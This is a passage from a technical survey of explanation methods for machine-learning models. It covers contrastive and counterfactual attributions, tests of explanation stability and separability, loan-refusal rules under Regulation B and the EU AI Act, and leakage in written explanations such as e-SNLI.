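An explanation can also contrast the input with other inputs. *DiffCAM* (2025) describes saliency maps that show how an example differs from a chosen reference group, which may belong to the same class. In the bank's case, the group could be approved applicants from the same town.

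*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) applies the idea to text classifiers. To explain why a model classified a review as negative, the method uses reference texts that the model scores below 0.001 for "negative". It subtracts a reference text's activations from the review's, layer by layer, and multiplies the difference by the gradient of the "negative" score and by attention weights. For the review "It is very slow.", the method gave its highest score to "slow", which an earlier method without the subtraction had not highlighted.

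Tests on four datasets of reviews support the choice of foil. Attributions were most faithful with references from other classes, less faithful with randomly chosen references, and least faithful with references from the same class. Han and colleagues also report that their method beat all eleven competitors when they deleted the highest-scoring words and measured how far the model's probability fell. However, the method produces many candidate maps and keeps only those that do well when it deletes the top words one by one. Some of its lead is probably due to this selection, because the selection uses nearly the same test as the evaluation.

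### Contrasting two possible next words

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words, so a question about why it chose one of them has tens of thousands of possible foils. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that ordinary attributions mix together the answers for different foils. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". An ordinary attribution gave most of the credit to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". Contrastive attributions identified "dog" as the important word when the foil was "crying", and "stop" when the foil was "walking".

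They adapted three methods. Two use gradients and simply replace the output for the target with the difference between the outputs for the target and the foil. The third erases one word at a time. If $q(t)$ and $q(f)$ are the model's outputs for the target and the foil, and a prime marks the output after erasing a word, the word's score is

$$\big[q(t) - q'(t)\big] - \big[q(f) - q'(f)\big]$$

Suppose the outputs are 8 for "barking" and 6 for "crying". If erasing "from" lowers both by 4, then "from" scores 0. If erasing "dog" lowers "barking" to 5 and raises "crying" to 6.5, then "dog" scores 3 + 0.5 = 3.5.

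To check the results, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Grammar determines which earlier word should matter, here "Katherine". Across twelve kinds of sentence, contrastive attributions generally ranked that word higher than ordinary attributions did, and the difference tended to be larger when the word was further from the end. Ordinary attributions didn't always beat random scores. The two models tested, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, are tiny compared with current models. The test also assumes that a model relies on the grammatically relevant word, so it measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

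They also generated contrastive attributions for 10,000 foils for a given target and grouped the foils whose attributions were similar. When the target was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it was a singular noun, one group consisted of plural nouns. A developer could therefore examine one attribution per group instead of one per foil.

### The extension to speech translation

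The contrastive score can fail when the model strongly prefers the target. Conti and colleagues encountered this in speech translation, where a model may have to choose a grammatical gender that the English doesn't specify. An Italian translation of "I was curious about that" needs either "curiosa" (feminine) or "curioso" (masculine). To find which parts of the recording influenced the choice, they masked random segments of its spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, and compared the probabilities of the two words before and after masking.

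Suppose that the feminine form has a probability of 0.9 and the masculine form 0.001, and that masking either of two segments lowers the feminine form to 0.3:

| Segment masked | Masculine form afterward | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.619 | 0.061 |
| Second | 0.00033 | 0.599 | 0 |

Masking the second segment divides both probabilities by three, so it has no effect on which gender the model prefers. Yet Yin and Neubig's formula, applied to probabilities, gives it nearly the same score as the first. The foil's probability is so small that it hardly matters, and the result is almost the same as without a foil. This explains why Conti and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between such maps and ordinary ones. They used a relative score instead:

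$$\frac{p(t)}{p(t) + p(f)} - \frac{p'(t)}{p'(t) + p'(f)}$$

These maps had a correlation of only 0.33 with the ordinary ones. The problem comes from using raw probabilities in the subtraction. When each of the two words is a single unit in the model's vocabulary, the fraction $p(t)/(p(t)+p(f))$ depends only on the gap between their logits, so subtracting logits would also give the second segment a score of zero.

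Conti and colleagues then deleted the highest-scoring parts of each recording and checked whether the new French translation still contained the word in either gender. With the difference score, fewer than 20% of the translations did after 2% of the input was deleted. With the relative score, more than 30% did even after 20% of the input was deleted. The parts with the highest difference scores evidently included sounds that the model needed to produce the word at all.

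Among translations that still contained the word, deleting the top 5% of the input by relative score changed more than 70% of feminine forms to masculine, but only about 30% of masculine forms to feminine. Conti and colleagues suggest that masculine may be the model's default, so no particular sound triggers it and deleting sounds can't remove it, but they leave this untested. If they are right, a heat map would still highlight parts of the recording even though nothing in it may explain why the model chose masculine over feminine.

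### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) illustrates counterfactual explanations with an applicant who had an income of £30,000 and was refused a loan, but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. The paper's definition requires all other variables to stay the same. The ideal counterfactual, called the "closest possible world", makes the smallest change that leads to a different outcome.

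The search for a counterfactual includes a foil, since someone has to specify the desired output. Yin and Neubig distinguish counterfactuals, which show how to change the input to get the foil Q, from contrastive attributions, which explain why the input led to output P instead of Q.

A common way to find a counterfactual is to minimize

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $x$ is the actual input, $x'$ is the changed one, $f(x')$ is the model's score for it and $y'$ is the desired score. The first term penalizes missing the desired score, the second penalizes large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

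Suppose that the bank approves any application with a score of at least 5.6, and that the score is 0.1 for every $1,000 of income plus 0.05 for every month at the current address. Our applicant, with $42,000 and eight months, scores 4.2 + 0.4 = 4.6. To compare dollars with months, we could divide each change by how much applicants typically differ, say $20,000 and 24 months, and add the results. Here are three changes that would just reach 5.6:

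| Change | Distance, scaled | Distance, unscaled |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 more income | 0.50 | 10,000 |
| 20 more months at the address | 0.83 | 20 |
| $5,000 more income and 10 more months | 0.67 | 5,010 |

With the scaled distance, the closest change is the extra income, which produces the letter about income. If the programmer had forgotten to scale, the method would have chosen the 20 months instead. Like the baseline of an attribution, the distance measure is a hidden choice that can change the reason given.

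The suggested raise also depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula is lowest at a raise of only $7,500, because the last $2,500 would increase the distance more than it would reduce the penalty. An applicant who earned that much more would be refused again. With $\lambda = 100$, the suggested raise is $9,975, which is still slightly too little. The search therefore has to keep increasing $\lambda$ until the score is close enough, and someone should check that the final suggestion changes the decision.

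Wachter and colleagues consider it an advantage that counterfactuals don't require the bank to reveal or even understand how its model works inside. They add that the closest change may not be the most useful, because some changes are impossible for the applicant or unlikely to happen.

### Pertinent negatives

Doctors often explain a diagnosis partly by what is missing. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The paper calls the absent features pertinent negatives and the present features that support the diagnosis pertinent positives.

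To find a pertinent negative for an input $x_0$ that the model assigned to class $t$, their method looks for a small addition $\delta$ that minimizes

$$c \cdot \max\Big(z_t - \max_{s\neq t} z_s,\; -\kappa\Big) + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert x_0+\delta - \mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

where the $z$'s are the logits for $x_0 + \delta$. (The method can also use probabilities.) The first term falls as class $t$ loses its lead over the others, until some other class leads by $\kappa$. The next two keep the addition small, and the one with $\beta$ also favors changing few features. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct typical inputs. It reconstructs unusual ones badly, so the term penalizes unrealistic additions. The constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each part.

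Suppose an application lists no guarantor, and its logits are 3 for refuse, 2 for refer and 1 for approve. Before any change, the maximum in the first term is 3 − 2 = 1. If adding a guarantor changes the logits to 1.5, 2 and 1.8, the maximum falls to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, or to $-\kappa$ if $\kappa$ is below 0.5. If no smaller addition works, the missing guarantor is a pertinent negative, and the bank could explain that it refused the loan partly because the application listed no guarantor. The new output is refer rather than approve because the method accepts whichever other class is easiest to reach, so the applicant cannot choose the foil.

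For pertinent positives, the method looks for the smallest part of the input that would receive the same class on its own. The formula is the same, except that $\delta$ must come from what is present, the model sees only $\delta$, and the first term becomes the lead of the strongest other class over $t$. For the flu patient, the method would treat every symptom outside $\delta$ as absent, including sputum and chills. A cough and a fever might then be enough for "flu", but only because the missing symptoms also count as evidence. If a doctor gave only the positive half of the explanation, it would fit pneumonia equally well, so the explanation needs the negative half to be specific.

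In one of Dhurandhar and colleagues' examples with handwritten digits, the pertinent negative for a 3 was a short horizontal line near the top. Adding it would have turned the 3 into a 5. Absence is easy to define in these images because the background is black and its pixels have a value of zero. For color images, they suggest treating the most common or median pixel value as absence. No salary value obviously represents absence, and choosing a baseline presents the same difficulty.

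### Scores gained by construction

A contrastive method can be guaranteed a high contrastivity score whatever the model has learned. With only two classes, there is just one other class to subtract, so the map for class 0 is $\phi^0 - \phi^1$ and the map for class 1 is $\phi^1 - \phi^0$. Each is exactly the negative of the other. For a molecule with five atoms, the maps might be:

| Atom | A | B | C | D | E |
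|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for class 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Map for class 1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The atoms with positive scores are A, B and E in the first map, and C and D in the second. The two sets have no atom in common, so Wang and Wang's method, like any other plain subtraction, gets a perfect contrastivity of 1 under Pope and colleagues' formula. It would also get 1 if the numbers in the first row were random.

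The maps may be correct, but the score is not evidence that they are good. "Why refuse rather than approve?" and "why approve rather than refuse?" concern the same gap between two logits, so whatever supports one answer must count against the other.

More classes don't always solve the problem. Subtracting the most likely other class makes the maps for any model's top two classes exact negatives of each other, since each is the other's foil. Eriksson and colleagues found that weighted maps for the top two species were almost complementary, because those two usually had most of the probability. Williamson and colleagues compare the top two classes in their overlap test.

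CASE probably benefits as well, though less directly. Suppose two classes have gradients of (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the model confuses each only with the other. The projection turns the gradients into (2.4, −0.8) and (−0.8, 2.4). Both classes originally drew on both features, but dropping the negative values leaves them with none in common. The effect should be weaker with three confused classes, which may not include the second most likely class. Still, some of CASE's success in that test probably comes from the formula.

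In a two-class model, CASE could produce a blank map. If the two gradients are exact negatives, they lie along the same line, so the projection removes everything. Williamson and colleagues knew that this could happen when gradients line up. They found no such case among 4,774 maps, but all of those maps came from models with many classes.

The same arithmetic probably explains why Grad-CAM, which subtracts nothing, scored at least 99.99% on all five of Pope and colleagues' two-class tasks, though this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested on their models. Training changes the two classes' final weights by equal and opposite amounts, so we can write them as $m + d$ and $m - d$, where $d$ is what training has added and $m$ depends only on the random starting values. If $m$ is small compared with $d$, the ordinary map for each class is already close to half the contrast between them.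 Wang and Wang make the related point that a binary classifier with a single output is contrastive to begin with.

Contrastive excitation backpropagation subtracts a map made with reversed weights, much as CLRP2 does. If the weights of the two classes were exact opposites, reversing one set would give the other, and this method should also have scored 100%. It scored between 73% and 97%, perhaps because the weights were only roughly opposite. A small mismatch would affect this method more because the two maps it subtracts have already converged, so the mismatch could be as large as the difference between them.

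An evaluator could settle the question by training the same two-class models on shuffled labels and measuring Grad-CAM's contrastivity again. If it stayed near 100%, the original scores would be weak evidence of what the models had learned. For methods that subtract, the evaluator could also score a random map together with its negative, and disregard any test on which that pair does as well as the method.

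## Specificity to the input: separability, continuity and generic reasons

If a bank sends one letter to everyone it refuses and another to everyone it approves, comparing explanations of the two classes won't show that the letters are generic. An evaluator has to compare explanations of different inputs to detect this. It is hard to decide how different those explanations should be, since two applicants with nearly identical files presumably deserve nearly identical letters.

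### Honegger's three axioms

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) proposed three axioms for attributions. In the table, $x_a$ and $x_b$ are inputs, $e_a$ and $e_b$ are their attributions, and $d$ is a distance.

| Axiom | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identical inputs get identical explanations | $d(x_a, x_b) = 0 \Rightarrow d(e_a, e_b) = 0$ |
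| Separability | Different inputs get different explanations | $d(x_a, x_b) \neq 0 \Rightarrow d(e_a, e_b) > 0$ |
| Stability | Similar inputs get similar explanations | $\rho_j > 0$ for every input $j$ |

The evaluator tests identity by explaining the same input several times, and separability by explaining many different inputs and looking for duplicate explanations. To test stability for a model that predicts a number, such as a price, the evaluator picks an input $j$, ranks all the other inputs by their distance from $j$, and ranks their explanations by their distance from $e_j$, the explanation of $j$. The Spearman correlation $\rho_j$ measures how well the two rankings agree. If the other inputs are A, B and C, from nearest to farthest, then $\rho_j$ is 0.5 when their explanations rank A, C, B and −1 when they rank C, B, A.

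For classifiers, Honegger sorts the explanations into as many clusters as there are classes and requires explanations of inputs with the same predicted class to fall in the same cluster. This is nearly the same calculation as target discriminativeness, so a bank that uses one generic letter per class also gets a perfect score.

Honegger tested LIME and SHAP against the axioms on two datasets. One model predicted house prices around Seattle, and two others predicted whether a machine would fail and in which of four ways. In the table, "trees" means a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and "network" means a small neural network.

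| Test | Data and model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, share satisfied | All three | 0% | 100% |
| Separability, violations | House prices, trees (28,670,670 pairs) | 134 | 28 |
| Separability, duplicates | Machines, trees (218,115 explanations) | 22,163 | 312 |
| Separability, duplicates | Machines, network (5,456 explanations) | 0 | 0 |
| Stability, average $\rho_j$ | House prices, trees | 0.49 | 0.70 |
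| Stability, explanations in the wrong cluster | Machines, trees | 164 | 316 |
| Stability, explanations in the wrong cluster | Machines, network | 26 | 2 |

LIME fails identity because it fits its simple model to randomly altered copies of the input. Fixing the random seed would make the explanations repeatable, but Honegger doesn't count that as a pass. This seems right, since the seed is arbitrary and another seed would give the applicant different reasons.

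A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish slight variation from complete inconsistency, so some later papers use graded measures. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) runs LIME repeatedly on the same image and averages the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) reports that LIME's consistency between runs depends heavily on the type of classifier. SHAP still tends to do well, and *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP's feature rankings the most stable on the datasets it tested.

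Honegger's separability percentages use different denominators for house prices and the machines. LIME scored 99.9995% on house prices, but that is a percentage of all ordered pairs of 5,355 houses. The 134 violations are 67 pairs counted in both directions, so up to 134 houses, or 2.5%, shared an explanation with another house. For the machines, Honegger counted explanations instead of pairs and reported 88.69% for LIME, although the counts give 89.8%.

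Honegger suspected that both methods produce more duplicates as the number of explanations grows. We should expect this, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the sample size. The network's sample was a fortieth the size of the trees' sample, so it contained about 1/1,600 as many pairs. If duplicates mostly come in twos, we should expect about 14 for LIME and none for SHAP on the network. The absence of SHAP duplicates there is therefore no evidence that SHAP separates inputs better on a network than on trees.

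Oddly, LIME never repeated an explanation for the same machine but produced over 22,000 duplicates across different readings. Honegger doesn't explain this. The separability test may have used a fixed seed together with LIME's option of sorting numbers into bins, which makes all inputs in the same bins look alike.

### Measuring continuity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how quickly an explanation changes around a particular input. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

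$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\lVert x - x'\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x - x'\rVert_2}$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how far away a neighbor $x'$ can be. Suppose that our applicant's income and length of residence, after scaling, are (0.50, 0.30), and that a neighbor has (0.53, 0.34). The two are 0.05 apart.

| Method | Attribution for our applicant | Attribution for the neighbor | Distance | Ratio |
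|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.20) | (0.57, 0.24) | 0.05 | 1 |
| B | (0.60, 0.20) | (0.20, 0.50) | 0.50 | 10 |

The estimate is the largest such ratio among neighbors within $\epsilon$. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each input only with real examples close to it.

In their experiments, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but not of a neural network. When they added faint noise to a handwritten digit, the model's confidence hardly changed, but the explanations often did, with the largest changes for LIME and for a method that covers parts of the image. They also searched for a nearly invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would disturb its saliency map. The change they found lowered the probability of "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the map completely different.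 Overall, methods that query the model with altered inputs were less stable than methods based on gradients.

The estimates are hard to compare between methods because they depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a method's scores by 100 would multiply its estimate by 100 without changing which features it ranks highest. Randomness can also inflate a method's estimate. If LIME's scores vary by 0.02 between runs, two inputs 0.001 apart can have a ratio of 20 even if the change of input had no effect. On the other hand, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed only 40 evaluations per search for LIME and SHAP, against 200 for the other methods, so they may have missed the worst cases for LIME and SHAP.

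One way to handle the noise is to measure it separately. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares the effect of sorting numerical features into bins with each method's variation between runs. With five bins, SHAP's attributions typically changed more than LIME's (0.0092 against 0.0026). A method can thus vary more from run to run and still change less when the input changes.

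The formula also ignores whether the model treats the two inputs alike. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone who earns less than $50,000 and judges everyone else by their savings. Applicants earning $49,900 and $50,100 have almost the same file but need different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss the related question of whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. They think someone debugging a model may want to see every influence, including erratic ones, while someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs explanations at least as stable as the model.

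Developers can also increase stability on purpose. SmoothGrad averages a model's gradient over many noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constants of SmoothGrad and a LIME variant have an upper limit proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by $\sigma$, the spread of the noise. As $\sigma$ grows, this limit approaches zero. An explanation with a Lipschitz constant of zero is the same for every input, so enough smoothing will make any explanation generic.

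### When separability requires too much

Separability and continuity don't contradict each other, because two similar applicants can receive slightly different explanations. Strict separability fails, however, when inputs differ only in something that doesn't affect the model. Honegger imagines two credit card transactions that differ only in the weather, which has no effect on a fraud detection model. Honegger accepts that an explanation method is behaving correctly when it gives the same reasons for both, even though this violates the separability axiom.

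Honegger restricts the axiom to models with no more degrees of freedom than they need, and suggests that two axioms by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan would guarantee this. They can't, because they apply to explanation methods, not to models. One of them makes the problem worse, because it includes the rule that a feature the model never uses must get a score of zero. The weather therefore scores zero in both transactions. Shapley values follow the same rule, and since nothing else differs between the transactions, exact Shapley values must be identical for both.

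Some of SHAP's duplicates may therefore be correct. This is quite likely for the tree-based models, which only check whether a number is above or below certain thresholds. They treat two houses on the same side of every threshold as identical.

Strict separability is also impossible when there are fewer possible explanations than inputs. A checklist of 20 reasons, from which the bank ticks one to four, allows 6,195 different letters. A bank that refuses 10,000 people has to send some of them the same letter, which is fine if it refused them for the same reasons.

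A weaker condition would apply only when the difference between two inputs matters to the model. Let $M(a,b)$ be the set of all inputs we can make by taking each feature from either $x_a$ or $x_b$, and let $f_y$ be the model's score for the target $y$. Then

$$\max_{x \in M(a,b)} f_y(x) - \min_{x \in M(a,b)} f_y(x) > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; e(x_a) \neq e(x_b)$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest difference in score worth explaining. Take the earlier bank whose score is 0.1 for every $1,000 of income plus 0.05 for every month at the address. Our applicant has $42,000 and eight months, for a score of 4.6, and applied on a rainy day. With $\tau = 0.1$, we get:

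| Other applicant | Range of scores | Strict separability | Weaker condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file, sunny day | 0 | Must differ | May be the same |
| $42,100, eight months | 0.01 | Must differ | May be the same |
| $38,000, 16 months | 0.8 | Must differ | Must differ |

The last applicant also scores 4.6, so comparing only the two scores would miss the difference. Combining one applicant's income with the other's length of residence reveals it, because the higher income with the longer residence would score 5.0 and the lower income with the shorter residence 4.2.

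For a letter that names reasons without amounts, we can replace the score with the decision and require different letters whenever some mixture of the two files would change it. Suppose the cutoff is 5.6. One applicant has $52,000 and four months, another has $42,000 and 24 months, and both are refused with a score of 5.4. Combining $52,000 with 24 months would give a score of 6.4 and a loan, so the bank shouldn't send them the same letter. This version is more lenient, however. If a low income and a recent default are each enough for refusal, the bank could send the same letter to an applicant with both problems and an applicant with only a low income.

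Continuity can then cover the remaining pairs by requiring similar explanations when no mixture changes the score by more than $\tau$. Markus and colleagues include a requirement of this kind in their definition of clarity.

### A constant explanation and an edge detector

The weaker condition requires only that explanations differ, so a bank could satisfy it by printing each applicant's file number on a standard letter. Two artificial explanation methods show what such tests miss. One draws the same map for every image and class, and the other is an edge detector, which never uses the model.

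The constant map has a Lipschitz estimate of 0, the best possible. The edge detector also does well. If it scores each pixel in a row by the difference from its neighbor, its estimate cannot exceed 2, whatever the model. It gives different maps to almost any two photographs, unless they differ only in something like overall brightness. The table also includes two other methods for comparison.

| Method | Identity | Separability | Continuity | Differs between classes | Changes when the model's weights are randomized |
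|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant map | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Edge detector | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Random pixels | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Edge detector with a watermark | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

An evaluator who tests only continuity would rank the constant map first. Adding an identity test wouldn't change that. Adding a separability test would eliminate the constant map but not the edge detector. To eliminate the edge detector, the evaluator has to change the class or the model while keeping the image the same.

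The watermark in the last row is a pattern that the program generates from the class name and the model's weights. It changes whenever either does, so the method passes all five tests although it explains nothing. These tests compare explanations with other explanations, so the evaluator has to compare the map with the model's behavior to catch this method, for instance by masking the highlighted regions and checking whether the score falls.

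Tests of how well an explanation fits the model can't replace the other tests, though. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, LIME's median fit to the model stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, where 1 is perfect, whether or not the features were binned. But with three bins, LIME's score for age changed by more than it varied between runs.

The constant map's results on Honegger's stability tests are less predictable. On house prices, all distances between its explanations would be zero, so the rank correlation would be undefined. On the machine data, readings without a failure were hundreds of times more common than any type of failure. If the identical explanations all landed in the "no failure" cluster, around 98% or more would count as correct, which makes the 99.5% to 99.96% that LIME and SHAP achieved less impressive. The results for each type of failure are more informative.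 For one type on the network, LIME's clusters had an overlap of 0.74 with the correct grouping, while SHAP's had 0.97.

### Specific reasons in American law

Regulation B, the American rule on loan refusals, applies to each letter separately and doesn't require that letters differ. According to the CFPB's commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, so the law requires faithfulness as well as specificity. The lender may not leave out any principal reason, but the commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. These two could conflict for a model that adds up many small effects. If 40 entries contributed equally to a refusal, four of them would account for only a tenth of it.

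The regulation's sample forms include a CFPB checklist of reasons, such as an insufficient number of credit references. Ticking the nearest box is not enough if it doesn't match the factor the lender used. The Federal Reserve's version of the instructions, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives the example of a lender that considers bank references but ignores those from finance companies. Its letter should cite "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant given the broader reason might collect more references from finance companies, which would not affect the decision.

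The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to newer models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covers the sample forms. Under Circular 2023-03, as Compliance Alliance quotes it, a lender breaks the law if the reasons it gives are too broad or vague to tell the applicant what mainly led to the refusal.

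The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons, but they no longer have the agency's guidance on what that means for complex models. The CFPB has since amended the regulation, effective July 21, 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns refusal letters. They cover disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs.

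### "Clear and meaningful" explanations in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

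The article doesn't define "clear" or "meaningful". A bank could describe its system's role to every applicant in the same words, but the main elements of a decision should depend on the case. BEUC, a European consumer organization, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, "your credit profile" would clearly be inadequate, and "length of residence" might be too, since the applicant can't tell what to dispute.

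The right has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the EU published an amending law in July 2026. That law postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. In the Council of the European Union's text, those rules apply to the systems that Article 86 covers only from December 2, 2027. The amendments leave Article 86 unchanged, but until that date there may be no system that legally counts as high-risk for its purposes.

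Even after that date, some people may have no right to an explanation. Under the amended transitional rules, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use by December 2, 2027, only if their design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030. A private bank that introduced its model in 2026 and never significantly changed it could apparently stay outside Article 86 indefinitely.

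## Written explanations: whether the text singles out one answer

A language model that writes a bank's refusal letters could give every applicant a different letter but still a generic reason, just by copying details from the applicant's file into a stock sentence. People do this too, as Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues found in *e-SNLI* (2018) when they paid more than 6,000 workers to write explanations.

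### Stock sentences in e-SNLI

The workers explained labels for about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" have the label "contradiction", and the worker explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

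Other workers saved effort by copying both sentences into a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed 56 such templates, according to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021). They flagged every explanation fewer than ten edits from a template and had those explanations, 11% of the total, rewritten. *NILE* (2020) describes a further filter that removed any training example whose explanation contained the whole premise or hypothesis, about 3% of the training set.

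An explanation can be generic because it fits several labels or because it fits many pairs:

| Explanation | Labels it fits | Pairs it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A restatement of the premise and the hypothesis | All three | Any, with the words changed |
| "A woman is a person" | Entailment or contradiction | Many that mention a woman |
| "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" | Neutral | Any neutral pair, with the words changed |
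| Holding a stick implies using one's hands | Contradiction | Very few |

The second example, from Camburu and colleagues, has the premise "A woman is in the park". The explanation "A woman is a person" shows why "A person is in the park" follows, but it shows equally well why "There is no person in the park" can't be true. It is fluent, true and relevant in both cases, yet a reader who saw only the explanation couldn't tell whether it supports the label "entailment" or "contradiction".

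The "just because" template, by contrast, makes the label obvious but gives no reason for it. Once a worker fills it in, the text is different for every pair, so it passes a separability test. It also passes a test of target discriminativeness because it reveals the label. Camburu and colleagues therefore had to look for templates directly.

### Recovering the label

To test target discriminativeness, Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. It was right 96.83% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. But the classifier didn't need to use the reasons, because the explanations that remained after filtering still followed patterns specific to each label. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists the patterns for entailment, including "X is a type of Y" and "X implies Y".

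Another of their experiments shows that an explanation's wording can reveal the label even when the explanation makes no sense. One network wrote an explanation for each pair, and a second network predicted the label from the explanation alone. For a premise about a doctor and an assistant looking through medical manuals and a hypothesis about a man eating a sandwich, the first network wrote that a person can't look at "a medical and a book" at the same time. The second network still correctly answered "contradiction", presumably because of the words "can not". The best version of this system labeled 81.71% of the test set correctly, but Camburu and colleagues judged only 64.27% of a sample of 100 explanations correct.

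### Adjusting for leakage

An explanation leaks if a reader can work out the model's answer from the text alone. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate that explanations written by people leak about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a collection of explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They don't regard leakage as a fault, and it would be odd to do so, since any honest letter explaining why a bank refused a loan also reveals the refusal. But leakage makes it hard to tell whether the reason itself helped the reader.

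Their solution uses a second language model, the simulator, which tries to predict the first model's answer. It does so from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough, the example goes into the leaking group. The gain for each example is

$$g_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]$$

where $x_i$ is the input, $\hat e_i$ the explanation and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. Each term is 1 if the simulator predicts the answer correctly from whatever is to the right of the bar, and 0 if it doesn't. The gain is therefore 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages the gains within each group and then averages the two results:

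$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{not leaking}} g_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{leaking}} g_i\right)$$

Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the groups. Suppose we have 100 explanations:

| Group | Explanations | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 72 | 90 | +0.20 |
| Not leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −0.10 |

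Without the adjustment, the explanations seem to help a lot, with an average gain of 0.17. But the LAS is only 0.05, because the explanations that don't reveal the answer are slightly harmful on average.

Hase and colleagues scored explanations written by people and by several systems built on T5, a 2019 language model. The table shows three of the systems, with figures in percentage points.

| Source of explanations | Simulator accuracy, e-SNLI | LAS, e-SNLI | Simulator accuracy, CoS-E | LAS, CoS-E |
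|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
| Explains every possible answer, then chooses one | 99.84 | 6.74 | 88.53 | 10.32 |
| Chooses an answer, then explains it | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |
| Explains without using its chosen answer | 93.72 | −15.83 | 81.05 | −7.07 |

The system that chose an answer and then explained it had the highest simulator accuracy on both datasets. On CoS-E, however, its LAS was about zero, so the simulator was probably relying on leaked answers.

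LAS has a weakness when nearly all explanations leak, because half of the score comes from the group that doesn't. For human-written explanations in e-SNLI, that group would contain only about 300 of the 10,000 test examples. The simulator also misclassifies some explanations as not leaking. Three of the researchers did the simulator's task on 600 examples, and they could tell the answer from the explanation in 87 of the 214 cases that the simulator had classed as not leaking.

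Asking people to rate the explanations doesn't avoid the problem. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings from online workers and found that leakage was a better predictor of these ratings than the simulator's accuracy when given both the input and the explanation.

### Comparing the support for each answer

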